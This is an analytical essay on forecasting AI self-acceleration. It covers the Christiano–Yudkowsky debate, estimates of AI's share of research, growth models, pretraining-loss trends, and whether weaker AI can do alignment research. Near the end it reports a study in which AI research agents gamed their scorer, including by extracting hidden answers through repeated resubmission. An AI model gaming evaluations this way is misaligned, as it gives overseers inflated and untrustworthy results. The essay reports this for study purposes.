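AI research doesn't have to wait for clinical trials, and its results improve the systems that help with the research. Forecasts of AI progress therefore depend heavily on when AI begins to speed up its own development. The speed-up comes late and suddenly if a system must surpass people before it can discover anything, but earlier and more gradually if weaker systems, or systems with uneven abilities, can make discoveries.

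Suppose that current systems are ten years of work, at today's pace, from surpassing humans across the board. If AI contributes nothing until then, the work takes ten years. If AI's contributions raise the pace each year by a quarter of today's pace, the same work takes just over six. Two forecasters who agree on how much work remains can therefore differ by about four years on when it will be finished.

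### Christiano's gradual change and Yudkowsky's sharp one

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster. Christiano expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do and to get gradually better at it, with no crucial threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He expected AI to make small contributions by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes well before it could double the pace of AI research.

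His reason was that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, so before any system does something spectacular, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive. He also expected early systems to learn on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first working alongside many people.

Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. In his 2021 conversations with Ngo, he said that self-improvement would take an already capable system much further, but was not how AI would reach human-level generality. They also discussed how Yudkowsky had missed that developers could get powerful abilities simply by using far more computing. He still thought that a sufficiently smart system outside human control would improve itself explosively. Together with his idea of a general core that arrives as a whole, this implies modest effects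 on research until the core arrives and enormous ones soon afterwards.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Christiano agreed that AI would eventually far surpass people, and that it could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* concludes that both men expect gradual improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its view, they disagree mainly about how hard it would be to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people.

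Gradual change can still be fast. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano now sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year unless developers slow down.

The record of 2026 supports Christiano on the order of events, because AI systems proved famous theorems and improved training programs while still failing easy questions about pictures. It can't show whether Yudkowsky is right about what a much more capable system would do next.

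### What share of AI research does AI do?

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed forecasting when AI could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which avoids the question of human-level AI. He called such AI PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, and said it might be much narrower than a general intelligence. He put the chance of AI that transforms the world at more than 10% by 2036 and about half by 2060.

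The proposal removes irrelevant skills from the forecast, but it still sets a threshold, because AI must be able to do "all" of the research. If AI did 90% of research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. A forecaster who expects gradual change needs to know what share of research AI does now and how fast that share is growing.

Patel reports in his November essay that Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate depends partly on Claude's judgement because Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models.

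If Claude did 26% of the work without using any human time, and people put all their time into the other 74%, output would rise by about 35% (1/0.74 = 1.35). METR found a larger effect. After three months inside the company, it concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The two figures measure different things, but if both are roughly right, much of the gain comes from Claude helping people with work they lead.

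In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training method later. Nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse and noisy, and METR had inside access. But if this explanation is right, the index is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

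Forecasters often measure an AI agent by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared the horizons that forecasters project from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, were more than 100 times too long for both.

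Naam's comparison and Anthropic's 26% can both be right. An agent may lead a quarter of a company's research if people break much of that research into short, checkable pieces. That agent would still be far from able to run a project lasting many months, which the most aggressive forecasts require.

### When progress sustains itself

In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, each generation of agents can solve only the problems within its reach. Growth in this model becomes explosive if each doubling of an agent's time horizon improves its research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation, without human input.

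Let k be the number of doublings of the horizon that each doubling causes in the next generation, and suppose people supply the first doubling. If k is 0.5, the following generations add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The total approaches two doublings, so progress stops once the horizon has grown about fourfold. If k is 0.8, the total approaches five doublings, or 32-fold growth. If k is 1.2, each generation adds more doublings than the one before, and ten generations produce about 26, which multiplies the horizon by more than 60 million.

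In the formal version, progress sustains itself if f(λ)β > 1, where λ is the height an agent can reach on the tree, f(λ) is the density of apples near that height, and β is the height the agent gains per apple. This condition does not depend on whether the agent exceeds human ability. An agent well below human ability can meet it if many easy improvements lie just out of reach, and one far above human ability can fail it if few improvements remain. The process could also start and then stall at a height where apples are scarce.

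The model does have a threshold, because people must pick a minimum number of apples before they can build the first useful agent. Until then, AI contributes nothing. That agent starts at the bottom of the tree, so the threshold concerns how much people have already learned rather than whether AI has overtaken them. Cunningham and Shetty call the model a proof of concept and give no measured value for k.

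Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks a similar question with the amount of computing held fixed. He defines

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the research inputs. If r is above 1, efficiency then more than doubles again, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

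Past data may exaggerate r, because some methods work much better in larger training runs and companies have kept enlarging theirs. In Davidson's invented example, a new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, and last year's methods would need 10²⁶ to match it, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had trained the new model with only 10²⁵ calculations, as many as it used last year, last year's methods might have matched it with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times.

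Davidson thinks the difference is probably too small to prevent an explosion. But in this example it lowers the growth rate, and so r, by about a quarter, which would matter if r were only slightly above 1. He wants AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it properly.

### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

On 22 November OpenAI published a different kind of data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. He therefore proposes tracking how well pretrained models predict before any further training.

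*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each piece of a test text before seeing it, and average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A lower loss is better. A model that gave the right piece a probability of 50% every time would have a loss of 0.69.

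*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its own computer code. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks major advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

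The figure of 0.76 does not mark a capability threshold for mathematical discovery. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 could disprove the unit distance conjecture with a small hint, while GPT-4.5 dates from when Patel was asking why models had discovered nothing. Their training after pretraining probably explains much of that difference. The post also quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster who extends the trend line to 0.70 may still not know what a model at that level will discover.

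In METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration. A fall as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

AI speeding up research is one possible cause, but gw (2026), a LessWrong user, thinks in *gw's Shortform* that a more ordinary explanation should be the starting assumption. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then used computing power it previously couldn't use. That fits the curve, which was almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

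Part of the bend may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about why loss broke its trend while two broader capability indexes, one of them ECI, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra written output. A model with a better loss may therefore gain less than expected when it can reason at length.

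In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss. Among models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, so roughly half of the progress in those models came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

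OpenAI's data show that pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but not why. To separate AI's contribution from the effects of delayed work and extra computing, a company would have to publish how much computing and human effort went into each model.

### Why the dates differ

Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind during the autumn. In November he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Other forecasts are much later, but they concern different milestones.

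| Forecaster, with date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
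| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Panel of superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Panel of experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and are conditional on the milestone arriving this century. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Both panels answered before the autumn's proofs.

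The panels' milestone also requires much more than discovery, because a system must be excellent in every such occupation. A model with uneven abilities could transform mathematics and AI research for years and still miss the milestone because it falls short in some ordinary office job. Someone can therefore consistently expect early discoveries and a milestone date near 2050, unless they also think automated research would quickly remove the remaining weaknesses.

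In the November debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo predicted that once AI had automated AI research, its current limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said the main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed while better AI uses them ever more efficiently, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thought the evidence justified only a 10% to 20% chance of this within three years.

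That disagreement is about computing power and data, and hardly at all about whether discovery requires superhuman intelligence. Erdil expects abilities to grow quickly, with AI by next year that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Even if Erdil learned that weak systems can make any kind of discovery, that would not settle whether ideas can replace chips.

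Patel's argument does depend on a threshold. He thinks AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models are best at, since companies want training recipes that work and care little about new theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Its main ingredient, a technique called attention, already existed, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If most advances are combinations of this kind, models do not need to invent concepts to speed up AI research.

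The argument is strongest where a company can score an idea quickly. But a new pretraining method, unlike a proof, may need an expensive run to show whether it works at full size. In Epoch AI's October test, models working with a noisy score failed to match a recent human training method. Patel has good evidence that much of AI research doesn't need new theory, but weaker evidence that the research is as easy to check as mathematics.

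### Can systems too weak to be dangerous do safety research?

The answer matters to alignment researchers because it affects whether AI can help them make superhuman AI safe. If useful research requires superhuman AI, any system able to help will itself be one that nobody yet knows how to control. If weaker systems can do useful research, people can use them for safety research first. In the 2021 exchange with Ngo and Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw this as one of the main points of disagreement and asked whether "non-scary cognition" could be enough to end the period of greatest danger.

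Christiano thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He also thought that in nearly every field checking a solution is much easier than producing one, so people could use alignment ideas they had been unable to find. He conceded that this does not remove the problem, since if people fail to solve alignment, AI may fail too.

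Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested the idea at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes, as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The teacher was a small language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat answers people preferred.

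The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct training labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, a result of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap.

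They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in an isolated computing environment. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a program that returned only a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best result was 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked far longer than the two people, so the comparison is weak evidence about skill per hour. But $22 an hour is cheap for research.

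People still made an important choice by giving each agent a different general direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches and did worse, because their attempts were no longer independent. Agents given a detailed, fixed workflow also did worse than agents that planned their own work, because the workflow pushed them into full experiments before they had tried an idea in a small test.

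The results carried over only partly. The best method also worked for judging mathematical answers and computer code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's ability before training, which was much lower on code. The researchers then tried a third method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

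The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some extracted the hidden answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Because the agents could submit without limit, the 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is, and the successful transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence.

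Opus 4.6 was far from surpassing humans across the board, yet it made progress on a real alignment problem, and the researchers spent much less time checking its methods than they would have spent inventing them. That supports Christiano's view, but only for problems where results can be scored. Wen and colleagues expect that designing tests agents can't exploit will become the main difficulty. No such test exists yet for many alignment questions, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tried.

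How quickly ideas can be tested affects which abilities arrive first. Attacks on software, unlike many alignment ideas, can be tested immediately. A system may therefore become dangerous in cybersecurity before it is useful in alignment research, even if it remains weaker than people at most things.
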